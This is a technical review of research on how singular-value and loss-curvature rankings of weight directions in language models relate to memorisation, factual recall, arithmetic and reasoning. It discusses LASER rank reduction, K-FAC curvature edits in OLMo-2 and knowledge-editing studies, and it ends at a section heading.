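A two-layer transformer trained with α = 0.5 predicted noise about half the time, matching the data. Removing its second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the correct answer to about 0.98. The model had learned the noise association within the first few steps of training and the lookup only later. Its second attention layer attended to correct answers that followed earlier triggers and ignored noise tokens in the same position.

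Chen and colleagues prove parts of this picture for a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. Their first theorem shows that, after a single training step from zero weights, the feed-forward layer favours the noise token by a margin proportional to α. The number of training sequences needed to make this margin reliable hardly depends on the vocabulary size N. The margin from the attention layer's value matrix is smaller by a factor of about N and needs on the order of N sequences to be reliable. The second theorem assumes unlimited data and a feed-forward layer that has already learned the noise. Under these assumptions, the next step makes attention prefer positions just after a trigger and, among those, the ones holding a correct answer. Both results cover only the start of training in a simplified model, so they do not establish where a full transformer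 ends up.

The third theorem concerns singular components directly. Without a feed-forward layer, one matrix has to store both the correct mapping and the noise. For two input tokens and α between 0.2 and 0.4, Chen and colleagues prove that the full matrix keeps predicting noise with probability α, while its strongest component alone comes to predict the correct token almost always. A small case shows why. Suppose that the tokens have orthogonal embeddings of length one, the weights start at zero, and noise follows a third of the time. At some point in training, the scores for each possible output are roughly:

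```
                           token A   token B   noise

full matrix     input A      3.0      -5.3      2.3
                input B     -5.3       3.0      2.3

strong part     input A      4.15     -4.15     0
(strength 8.3)  input B     -4.15      4.15     0

weak part       input A     -1.15     -1.15     2.3
(strength 4.0)  input B     -1.15     -1.15     2.3
```

The full matrix gives the correct token a probability of 67% and noise 33%. The strong part of the matrix distinguishes the two inputs, and the weak part contains their shared tendency towards noise. Deleting the weak part raises the correct token's probability to 98%.

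Chen and colleagues say the proof extends easily to more tokens, but in this small version the order of the strengths does not carry over. With N inputs, the ratio of the shared part's strength to that of the other components approaches (N − 1)/√(N + 1) as training continues, which is 0.58 for two inputs but 1.34 for four. With four or more inputs, the noise would end up in the strongest component, and rank reduction would keep it. The theorem shows that the two kinds of information can fall into separate singular components, but not that generic associations belong at the weak end of the spectrum.

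### The same competition in Pythia and on mathematics problems

In Pythia-1B, with the prompt "Madrid is located in", LASER cut the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised the probability of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. Chen and colleagues also used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer, Mary, is in the prompt. Across 100 such sentences, at training step 14,000, LASER raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. Earlier checkpoints were consistent with the synthetic task, since the model predicted "the" from about step 10 and began to prefer the correct name only after about step 2,000.

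This kind of deletion helped the model recall a stored fact and give an answer taken from the context. It separated both from generic continuations without separating recall from reasoning.

The Madrid example also raises a doubt about LASER's main result. When allowed to continue, the full Pythia model wrote "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", and when the prompt ended in "the country of", it predicted "Spain" without any deletion. Scoring only the first token made it look as if the model lacked the fact. On CounterFact, Sharma and colleagues allowed GPT-J a single token, and it gained 11 points, while they allowed Llama-2 up to ten tokens, and it gained two. RoBERTa also had only one token but gained only two points, so the scoring rule cannot fully explain GPT-J's gain, though it may account for much of it.

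GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, is a more demanding test of reasoning. With one worked example in the prompt, LASER raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gained about a point with one example and lost two with eight, and its instruction-tuned version lost almost three. Perhaps several examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, so the deletion has little left to fix and the harm it does becomes visible. If so, the weak components contribute something to solving the problems.

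### Weak components that a model needs

Staats and colleagues, whose comparison of trained and random spectra appeared above, also sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. Removing the strongest tenth always raised perplexity a great deal. In the feed-forward matrices, where they had found singular values below the random range, removing the weakest tenth did more harm than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum.

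They then fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs when they deleted the weakest tenth before fine-tuning, but dropped sharply when they deleted it afterwards. They conclude that weak components become important mainly through fine-tuning, which would explain why LASER, applied to models without further fine-tuning, could improve accuracy by deleting them.

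This explanation is incomplete. In the first condition, fine-tuning came after the deletion and could repair the damage, so the result doesn't show that the components were unimportant beforehand. The Pythia model was not fine-tuned, yet its weakest feed-forward components mattered. The two studies also agree more than they seem to. LASER also raised perplexity, which is what Staats and colleagues measured in Pythia. A deletion can make a model slightly worse at predicting text in general but better at one kind of question.

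A direction with a small singular value can have a large effect on predictions in the unembedding, the model's final matrix. This matrix converts the last hidden state into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Slightly raising one of their logits and lowering the other can reverse the prediction, while the same change to two implausible tokens has almost no effect. A singular value measures a direction's effect on all tokens equally, so a direction that separates only a few leading candidates can have a small one.

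Weilun Xu tested this in ten models by replacing the part of the hidden state along the weakest 5% of directions with its average value. Compared with random changes of equal length, this moved the logits less but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. But the predictions changed more than under random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. Across most of the spectrum, the effect on predictions per unit of logit change was within about a factor of two of that of random changes, and it rose steeply only at the weak end. Compressing the unembedding by dropping its weakest components raised loss more than dropping random directions did.

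### Strong components and general ability

A study of model editing supports the opposite emphasis. Engineers can correct a fact by adding a small update to a feed-forward matrix, but the whole model often breaks down after thousands of such edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this to damage in the strongest singular components. They rebuilt feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B from only the strongest components, which together made up 5% of the total "energy", their term for the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark.

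How much ability that figure represents depends on what guessing would score, and most of these tasks have two possible answers. If the original model scored 80%, for example, random guessing would "recover" 62.5% of its performance. Badly damaged models in the same study fell to nearly zero, so the reduced model had at least kept the ability to give answers in a usable form. The figure is weaker evidence that a few strong components hold most of the model's language understanding.

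Zhang and colleagues also added random disturbances of equal size to different parts of the spectrum. Disturbing the strongest input directions did severe damage, and disturbing the weakest did little. But this test does not isolate the role of singular values. If a random disturbance has size ε and acts on a group of input directions v₁, …, v_g, the expected squared change in the output for an input x is

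ε² × the average of (vⱼ · x)² over the group.

No singular value appears in the expression. The experiment measures how far the layer's inputs extend along each group of directions and how much the resulting errors affect later computation. *SVD-Attention* (2026) makes the related point that, in attention, a singular value measures how much a direction can amplify an interaction, but not whether real tokens differ along it.

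The editing experiments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in 20 rounds. Performance held for about ten rounds but had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth, when the leading singular directions were nearly orthogonal to the original ones. They then filtered each edit, removing every part that read from a strong input direction or wrote to a strong output direction. With this filter, 95.6% of 10,000 CounterFact edits made with a standard editing method succeeded, up from 62.3%. Across the editing methods they tried, the edited models kept an average of 86% of their original general performance.

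An editor can therefore write thousands of new facts into weak directions while leaving general language skills mostly intact. This asymmetry is real, but it doesn't show where pretraining put existing facts. The edits also damaged some of those existing facts. On prompts about similar subjects with the same relation, which the edits should not have affected, the model preferred the correct answer 89.7% of the time before editing and 62.2% afterward, where guessing would give 50%. On ZsRE, a second dataset whose control questions are unrelated to the edits, the score stayed at about 32%. Changes confined to weak directions can evidently disturb closely related facts but leave more distant ones largely unaffected.

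### A matrix that keeps its energy and loses the skill

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Yongzhong Xu, 2025) describes an extreme case of a skill that depends on weak components. Xu trained small transformers, with 0.3 to 2.2 million parameters, on addition, multiplication and a sum of squares at once, all modulo 97. The tasks shared the main layers but had separate output layers. Every model eventually solved new problems with at least 97% accuracy on average.

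He then took the SVD of the change in each weight matrix since the start of training and cut all the shared matrices to the same rank. At rank 50, the cut matrices kept about 88% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values), but accuracy was at chance, about 1%. No model had fully recovered at rank 64, and recovery typically took 80 to 100 or more components per matrix.

The name "holographic encoding" comes from a contrast with another way of compressing the same models. Yongzhong Xu recorded the weights throughout training and found the main directions along which all of them had moved together. Five of these directions were enough to rebuild models with 93% to 99% accuracy. He concludes that the learned algorithm consists of coordinated changes across all the matrices, which decomposing each matrix separately cannot isolate.

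The chance-level result is less surprising than it seems given that 88% of the squared energy was kept. Losing the other 12% leaves an error of √0.12, or about 35% of the size of the change, in every shared matrix at once. Accuracy at rank 64 also varied with the training recipe, from 3% to 87%, and was usually lower with stronger weight decay. But the overall shape of the spectrum was nearly the same in all these models, so it could not have predicted which ones would stay accurate.

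Another of his experiments comes closer to a test of separate subspaces. For each task, he found the ten directions in weight space to which that task's error was most sensitive and removed them from the trained weights. Removing the addition directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other tasks by no more than 1%. Some of this selectivity is inevitable because the tasks have separate output layers. Selectivity was lower in the shared layers, where the damage to the other tasks was roughly 6% to 21% of the damage to the target task. Even so, removing directions chosen by their effect on a task partly separated three skills that truncation by singular value had destroyed together.

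### Which of the results conflict

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when the set-ups are compared.

| Study | Where the cut or change was made | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Usually one matrix, chosen for each task | Mostly short factual answers |
| Staats and colleagues | All matrices of one type in Pythia, nearly all matrices in BERT | Prediction of ordinary text, yes-or-no questions |
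| Zhang and colleagues | Feed-forward matrices | Language understanding, success of edits |
| Yongzhong Xu | All shared matrices at once, change since initialisation only | Exact arithmetic |

LASER's best result came from an extreme cut to one late layer, picked from hundreds of candidates because it helped. This does not imply that the same cut would be harmless throughout the network, and Sharma and colleagues found that cuts to early layers did harm. Partial recovery on GLUE is also consistent with total failure on modular arithmetic, because a two-choice question leaves much more room for error than arithmetic with 97 possible answers.

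The percentages of energy are not comparable either. In a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1, the strongest component holds 9% of the energy (10/110) by Zhang and colleagues' definition and 50% (100/200) by the squared definition.

Studies disagree about where in the spectrum fine-tuning has its effects. Staats and colleagues locate them mainly in the weak components. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that the strongest singular directions barely rotated during fine-tuning, and that swapping the top 30 between BERT models fine-tuned for different language tasks reduced accuracy only slightly. They could also adapt a model by adjusting only the part of the matrix that acts within its strongest directions. Both findings can hold if fine-tuning can use either end of the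 spectrum, but then task skills don't have to be stored at one particular end.

### Does size predict function?

Deleting the strongest components caused large damage in every study that tried it. Singular value size is a poor guide to the importance of weak components, which can be dispensable, harmful to a particular answer, or essential, depending on the matrix and the task. *Beyond Components* (2025) found that, on Mary-and-John sentences, a learned selection of singular directions reproduced the original model's behaviour substantially better than selecting those with the largest singular values.

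LASER improved GPT-J's recall of facts by deleting the weakest 99% of a matrix's components, which suggests that strong components are enough to retrieve some rare facts. Zhang and colleagues associate strong components with general abilities and put new facts in weak ones. Together, these results do not show that strong components handle reasoning and weak ones hold facts, because that split would not by itself explain why LASER's deletions helped.

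The deletion studies can't show whether recall and reasoning occupy separate subspaces, because none of them scored the same cut on matched tests of both. Sharma and colleagues came close, but they chose a separate intervention for each dataset. For GPT-J, the best cut for CounterFact was in the last layer, and the best cut for Epistemic Reasoning was in the layer before it. Both cuts kept 1% of the same type of matrix, so they don't suggest separate locations.

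The closest to a joint test is Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*. Instead of deleting components, they stretched or compressed the spectrum of two feed-forward matrices in every layer. If g is the geometric mean of a matrix's singular values, each value σ becomes

g × (σ/g)^(1+α).

With α = 0.2, a singular value at twice the mean rises to 2.3 times the mean, and one at half the mean falls to 0.44 times the mean. A negative α pulls both towards the mean. The singular directions stay the same.

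Luan and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models on 118 groups of benchmark questions. They had a judge rate how much each group required factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning, then fitted the changes in score to those ratings. Strong stretching lowered the language and deduction components more reliably than the factual one. Moderate compression sometimes improved factual performance. These effects varied considerably between models.

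This is weak evidence that deduction depends more than recall on the balance between strong and weak components. That would count against the idea that reasoning sits in the strongest components, since stretching makes those stronger. But stretching changes both ends of the spectrum at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the loss. The factual and deductive scores also come from a statistical fit, not from separate tests, and questions in such benchmarks often need both abilities. Luan and colleagues also report no setting that reliably harms recall but not deduction, which a double dissociation would require.

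Their largest single gain is also hard to interpret. On GSM8K, compression raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 32.4% to 55.1% when the model was instructed to answer without showing steps. Under the same instructions, the best setting on MATH, a harder problem set, added only 1.6 points, and it stretched the spectrum instead of compressing it. When the model could write out its reasoning, no setting beat the original model on MATH. If compression had strengthened mathematical reasoning in general, the gain should have carried over to MATH.

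## Sorting weight directions by loss curvature

Merullo and colleagues ranked the parts of a weight matrix by loss curvature instead of singular value. Loss curvature is how sharply the model's error curves upward as the weights move in a given direction. If the error has zero slope at the starting weights, moving them a distance t along a direction with curvature h raises the error by about ½ht². The researchers deleted the low-curvature parts of a language model and tested the same edited model on memorised text, facts, arithmetic and logic. The deletion studies above lacked this kind of joint test.

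### Why memorised text can look both sharp and flat

Earlier work linked memorisation to high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed measuring how much a network has memorised a training image by the curvature of the loss around that image, averaged over training. Goodfire's intuition for weights is that a slight change to the relevant weights breaks an exact memory but disrupts a general pattern less.

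Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which reverses the relation. To put the averaging argument of Bernstein and colleagues in numbers, suppose that 1,000 examples all depend on one shared direction, each with a curvature of 1 along it. The model has also memorised one of them, which has a curvature of 100 along a private direction that no other example uses. For that example, the private direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, however, the curvature is 1 along the shared direction and only 0.1 along the private one.

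Curvature also depends on the model's confidence. Merullo and colleagues compute it with next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the curvature with respect to the gap between their scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A model reciting a passage is nearly certain of each token, so those tokens add little curvature in any direction. The same is true of an easy inference, so this effect does not distinguish memory from reasoning.

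Even for single examples, curvature is an imperfect sign of memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in image generators, a gap between the curvature on training images and on new ones marks the shift to memorising. But the curvature at a single image did not reflect how often the model had copied it. This paper and the work of Garg and colleagues both measure curvature with respect to the input, not the weights, so they support the curvature edit only by analogy.

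### From two covariance matrices to an edit

Computing the exact curvature is impractical for a large weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs has about 45 million weights, and its Fisher information, which has an entry for every pair of weights, would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Fisher information using two much smaller matrices, A and G. At each token, the layer has an input vector a and a gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. A is the average of aaᵀ over many tokens, which is the activation covariance without the mean subtracted, and G is the average of ggᵀ.

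The edit has five steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and collect A and G. Because the model supplies its own "correct" tokens, this needs no labels.
2. Find the eigenvectors p₁, p₂, … of G, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and the eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … of A, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, ….
3. Write the weight matrix as a sum of terms cᵢⱼpᵢqⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = pᵢᵀWqⱼ.
4. Rank the pairs by λᵢμⱼ and keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total.
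5. Set the remaining coefficients to zero and rebuild the matrix.

For one token, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is gaᵀ, and its component along pqᵀ is (p · g)(q · a). The curvature along pqᵀ is therefore the average of (p · g)²(q · a)² over tokens. K-FAC treats the two squared factors as independent and multiplies their separate averages. When p and q are the corresponding eigenvectors, these averages are λᵢ and μⱼ, so the estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.

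Take λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), and suppose for simplicity that the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, so that the coefficients are just the entries of the matrix. For the matrix from the worked decomposition in the first section, a 60% threshold gives:

```
         curvature        weights       after the edit

         q1    q2         q1    q2         q1    q2
p1       12     4          3     0          3     0
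p2        3     1          4     5          0     0
```

The curvatures add up to 20, and the first pair accounts for 12 of that, or 60%, so the edit keeps only that pair. A 90% threshold would keep three pairs and still delete the 5, the largest weight in the matrix.

The SVD pairs each input direction with one output direction, whereas the curvature basis pairs every input direction with every output direction, so the large matrix above has about 45 million components in this basis. A deleted component can share its input direction with one that survives, as the pairs with curvatures 12 and 3 do here. The deleted and surviving parts have matrix separation, as defined in the first section, but need not have input or output separation.

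The ranking also does not account for the size of the weights. To second order, deleting a component raises the loss by ½λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ². In the example, deleting the pair with curvature 1 raises the loss by 12.5, while deleting the pair with curvature 4 does not change the loss because its weight is already zero.

Models that compute the same function can have different curvature rankings, just as they can have different spectra. In many feed-forward layers, a gate multiplies the output of an "up" matrix before a "down" matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. Multiplying a row of the up matrix by 10 and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged, but reduces the gradient for that hidden unit by a factor of 10 and its curvature by a factor of 100. The same threshold might then keep the unit in one version and delete it in the other.

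### How far to trust the approximation

K-FAC simplifies the curvature by ignoring correlations between layers, as *AI Engram* (2026) explains. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes is untrue in practice. EK-FAC refines this method by keeping the same eigenvectors but measuring the curvature for each pair of eigenvectors directly instead of multiplying two averages.

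The independence assumption makes K-FAC underestimate the curvature of rare associations. Suppose that 1% of tokens have inputs along q and gradients along p, all of length one, and that the other tokens have neither. The curvature along pqᵀ is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and estimates 0.0001. The estimate is too low by a larger factor when the association is rarer. This bias may help the edit find rarely used memories, but it would push a rarely used rule just as far down the ranking.

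In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) tested the approximation on an image network small enough for its curvature to be calculated exactly. They trained it on handwritten digits, then on pictures of clothing, allowing the second round of training to change the weights only in directions that were flat for the digit task. K-FAC and EK-FAC preserved digit recognition roughly as well as a more exact curvature matrix did. The activation covariance alone did worse, so the gradient part of the calculation helps. Merullo and colleagues warn that K-FAC may estimate the smallest eigenvalues inaccurately, but this should hardly affect an edit that deletes all the corresponding directions.

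### Recitation in OLMo-2

The main experiments use the seven-billion-parameter (7B) and one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the Dolma corpus that the 7B model had memorised. They used half to choose the edit's settings and the other half to test the edit. They used another 512 famous quotations only for testing.

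They tried single layers and combinations of up to three, with thresholds from 60% to 90%. Their final edit keeps 60% of the total curvature in the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. They compared it with two alternatives. One deletes singular components and worked best in layer 21. The other, BalancedSubnet (BSN), learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model does badly on a list of passages to forget but well on other text.

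| Model | Edit | Dolma passages recited exactly, % | Quotations recited exactly, % | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| 7B | Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 7B | BSN | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| 1B | None | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| 1B | Curvature | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| 1B | BSN | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.4 |

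BSN suppressed Dolma passages but left most quotations intact, presumably because it had learned to forget Dolma text. The curvature and SVD edits carried over to quotations much better. On the 7B model, the two edits differed by only two of 500 Dolma passages and about seven of 512 quotations, and the SVD edit had slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit had a clearer lead when near-verbatim answers also counted as recitation, with 24% of quotations recited against 30% for the SVD edit. On the 1B model, the curvature edit led by 12 percentage points on exact quotations, too large a gap to attribute to chance.

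Recitation alone therefore gives only modest support for ranking by curvature instead of singular value. Merullo and colleagues did see odd text, such as missing function words, in two samples from the SVD edit, which resembles LASER's suppression of words like "the". They saw no such problem with the curvature edit, which does not lower the rank of the matrix. But their task scores compare the curvature edit only with BSN, so it is unknown whether the SVD edit would also have spared logic and harmed facts. That comparison would show whether the pattern has anything to do with curvature.

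The curvature edit doesn't need a list of passages to forget, but Merullo and colleagues did need known memorised passages to choose its layers and threshold. They acknowledge this and hope future work can remove the need. They based these choices on recitation and general text quality, whereas LASER chose a separate cut for each dataset, so their choices did not directly favour the later results on logic and facts. However, those results come from one set of layers, and the tasks might rank differently if other layers were edited.

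The edit does not erase memories completely either. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly matching text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim full removal and expect that some memories could return with further training. In sample outputs, the edited 7B model no longer followed "Double, double toil and trouble" with the next line of *Macbeth*, but it still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. Text repeated very often in the training data may depend on directions sharp enough to survive the edit.

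### Images with wrong labels

Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers on images, 10% of which had random labels, to study cases where memorisation conceals a correct answer. A model can learn the random labels only by memorising them, but a good model should still be able to predict the correct ones. Passages memorised by a language model have no such concealed correct continuation.

Editing the first and last feed-forward layers at a 75% threshold cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model gave the correct label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. An SVD edit that kept 5% of the components in the same layers removed the wrong labels equally well, but it recovered fewer correct ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

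This is better evidence for the curvature ranking than the 7B recitation results. The model had evidently learned general features that its memorised labels were overriding, and the curvature edit preserved more of those features. With stronger weight decay during training, memorised and ordinary images tended to differ more in which parts of the curvature spectrum they activated. However, random labels are an extreme case of memorisation, and the experiment did not test facts that a model should keep.

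### A range of losses across tasks

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited 7B model on a wide set of benchmarks and reported the share of its original accuracy that it kept:

| Type of task | Accuracy kept | Example (accuracy before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
| Open-book answering | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a relevant page: 76.0% → 72.0% |
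| Closed-book facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page: 78.0% → 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% | Famous quotations: 99.9% → 16.1% |

TriviaQA gives the best-controlled comparison, because both versions test trivia knowledge and differ mainly in whether the prompt supplies a source. The edit lowered the score by 13 points without the source and by four with it. The model evidently lost some access to stored facts but kept most of its ability to find an answer in a text, though that ability requires little reasoning.

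The 95–106% range makes the evidence on logic look more consistent than it is. On a test of formal fallacies, accuracy fell from 54% to 52%, which is 96% retention. But the test has only two possible answers, so the original model barely beat guessing and had little skill to lose. A two-answer puzzle about who is lying is more informative because accuracy stayed at about 82%, well above chance. On a task of ordering three objects from clues, where guessing would score 33%, accuracy rose from 56% to 61%.

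Small gains are weak evidence that the edit improves reasoning. The edited model answers 12 more of the 250 true-or-false expressions correctly. Merullo and colleagues print one of the corrected answers, for the expression "False or not (True) and False". The edited model groups the terms wrongly and evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, just as the original model did. It then joins the two parts with "and" where the original used "or", so it reaches the correct answer, false, through invalid reasoning.

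BSN raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet the model kept 98% of its original accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA and 90% on GSM8K. BSN cut accuracy on sports questions from 84% to 66% and on word sorting from 14% to almost zero. The curvature edit therefore did not impair factual recall and arithmetic simply because those abilities fail first under any edit of this strength.

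To find out why performance dropped more on some tasks than others, Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly different inputs activated the components at the top and bottom of the curvature ranking. Memorised passages activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions that came with the relevant fact. Simple sums also activated the bottom half more than ordinary text did. The more a task activated the bottom half, the more its performance dropped.

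This measure leaves out the gradient directions, which the ranking also uses. The output of the component pqᵀ for an input x has length |q · x|, because the gradient direction p has length one. The measure therefore depends only on how far the input extends along q. It shows that arithmetic and memorised text have inputs in similar directions, which is weaker than showing that they use the same weights.

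### Common facts survive better than rare ones

Accuracy also fell more for some facts than for others. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as a country's largest city, and ordered them roughly by how often the subject and object appear together in training data. Accuracy on the most common relations rose or fell by a few points. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by as much as 78% of its original value.

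The arrangement is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data and reflects how easily that model formed a regular representation of each relation. Relations differ in difficulty as well as frequency. Still, the averaging argument predicts this result, and a clean split between facts and reasoning does not explain it. A fact used in many training examples can survive an edit that removes a rarer fact of the same kind.

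This also limits the practical use of the edit. It might remove private information about an obscure person, but it could well leave behind the name of a minister who has just left office, repeated in thousands of news stories.

### The arithmetic puzzle

The edited model's performance on mathematics fell at least as much as its performance on closed-book facts. It should have fallen much less if low-curvature directions held memory and high-curvature directions held reasoning. One GSM8K problem helps explain the loss. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly finds that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and it sets up the right sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but it gives the total as 220 instead of 260.

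The original model had written the same steps with the correct total. Goodfire concludes from this and similar cases that arithmetic errors cause most of the loss on mathematics benchmarks and that reasoning remains intact. Other scores fit this view. Accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science part stayed at 26%. Multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, well below the range reported for mathematics as a whole. Counting the objects in a list, which most benchmarks would class as reasoning, fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

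However, a few matching solutions do not establish how many of the errors are arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues note that not all the edited model's answers stay so close to the original. One could count the errors of each type, or give the edited model a calculator and measure how much of its lost GSM8K score it recovers.

It is less clear why arithmetic should depend on the same directions as memorised text. Merullo and colleagues suggest either that the model has memorised the sums or that exact calculation needs directions used for only a narrow range of inputs. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described would fit the second explanation, since each heuristic applies to only some numbers.

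*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the same 28 hidden units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, only about 0.2% of the units in that layer, do the addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The 28 units fall into groups, each of which computes a remainder. For example, one group determines whether the sum is odd or even, and another finds its last digit.

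Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model uses this mechanism by copying part of its internal state from a sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months. The model then tended to answer February, whatever the question. They could also change answers by altering the remainders directly, but only when they made the signals ten times their normal size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* therefore describes the account as "compelling, but incomplete".

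A mechanism like this is a rule in the ordinary sense, because one procedure handles several kinds of problem. But most text contains no sums, so few tokens would use the mechanism, and its average curvature could be low. Feucht and colleagues studied a different model and did not measure curvature, so nobody has yet shown that the curvature edit removes such units. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions might contain precise, sophisticated structure as well as memories.

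Arithmetic is thus a problem for a simple partition between reasoning and memory. If it counts as reasoning, the edit damages reasoning. Classifying it as memory defends the partition only if there is evidence besides the edit that the model memorises sums, and the addition mechanism in Llama is evidence against this. The results fit the continuum hypothesis better, because it predicts that common facts should survive the edit and rare rules should fail. The results on relations support the first prediction, and arithmetic may be an example of the second.

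The edit also does not establish a double dissociation, which would require a second edit that impairs reasoning but spares factual recall. Deleting the sharpest directions would probably not have that effect, because it would damage whatever most text depends on, including the retrieval of facts.

### Learning in the flat directions

Researchers have also used the ranking to add new material in low-curvature directions instead of deleting what is there. Ikram and colleagues measured K-FAC curvature on Wikipedia text, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 new facts, removing the high-curvature part of each update. With a question-and-answer prompt, the model answered correctly for 80.5% of the facts, and its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the same model only 46.8% of the facts and cut its GSM8K score to 50.0%.

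This result and the arithmetic result can both hold if low-curvature directions contain existing skills as well as spare capacity. Deleting everything in those directions removes the components arithmetic uses, but a modest update that adds thousands of facts can leave them mostly unchanged. A matrix with tens of millions of low-curvature components has room for many updates that barely overlap with the ones arithmetic uses.

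Models can also learn new skills through updates along flat directions. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restricts fine-tuning to a smaller low-curvature space. It discards the leading eigenvectors on both the input and output sides and builds the update only from the rest. In the worked example, a threshold of 75% on each side would leave only the pair with curvature 1. The update therefore excludes the layer's most common input directions and the output directions to which predictions are most sensitive.

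After training on 100,000 mathematics examples, the small model Gemma-3-1B rose from 0% to 36.9% on GSM8K, the same score as with unrestricted fine-tuning. Its closed-book TriviaQA score fell from 35.7% to 32.5%, compared with 22.5% under unrestricted fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B reached 58.4% on GSM8K, and its TriviaQA score fell from 64.4% to 58.7%, versus 44.9% under unrestricted fine-tuning. Starting scores of exactly zero suggest that the base models failed partly because of the answer format, so not all of the gain is new mathematical ability. Training on code gave a similar result without that problem. Llama-2-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 1.8% to 39.6%, while its TriviaQA score fell by only about one point.

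Xiao and colleagues also ran a control that the deletion experiments lack. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about invented authors, restricting the weight updates to low-curvature, high-curvature or random directions, with the same number of dimensions each time. The low-curvature updates removed more of the target facts. At the highest learning rate, only the high-curvature and random updates reduced the model's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

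So the choice of flat directions matters, not only the number of directions that an edit may change. But models learned new facts, forgot old ones, and trained on mathematics and code within the same kind of space. A direction is flat when the reference text depends little on it. Xiao and colleagues estimated the curvature for the mathematics and code runs from 256 samples of web text, so the directions used for any skill that such text rarely needs could count as flat, including those for a general method of reasoning.

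## Tests of the curvature account on other data and models

The curvature edit relied on the K-FAC approximation, and its language results came from one model family, OLMo-2. Bernstein and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher information matrix exactly, without K-FAC. This matrix measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. They kept only the part of a layer's weights along the matrix's top k eigenvectors, set the rest to zero, and retested the network. They also designed the training data, so they knew what each network had to memorise.

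### Where memorised content separated

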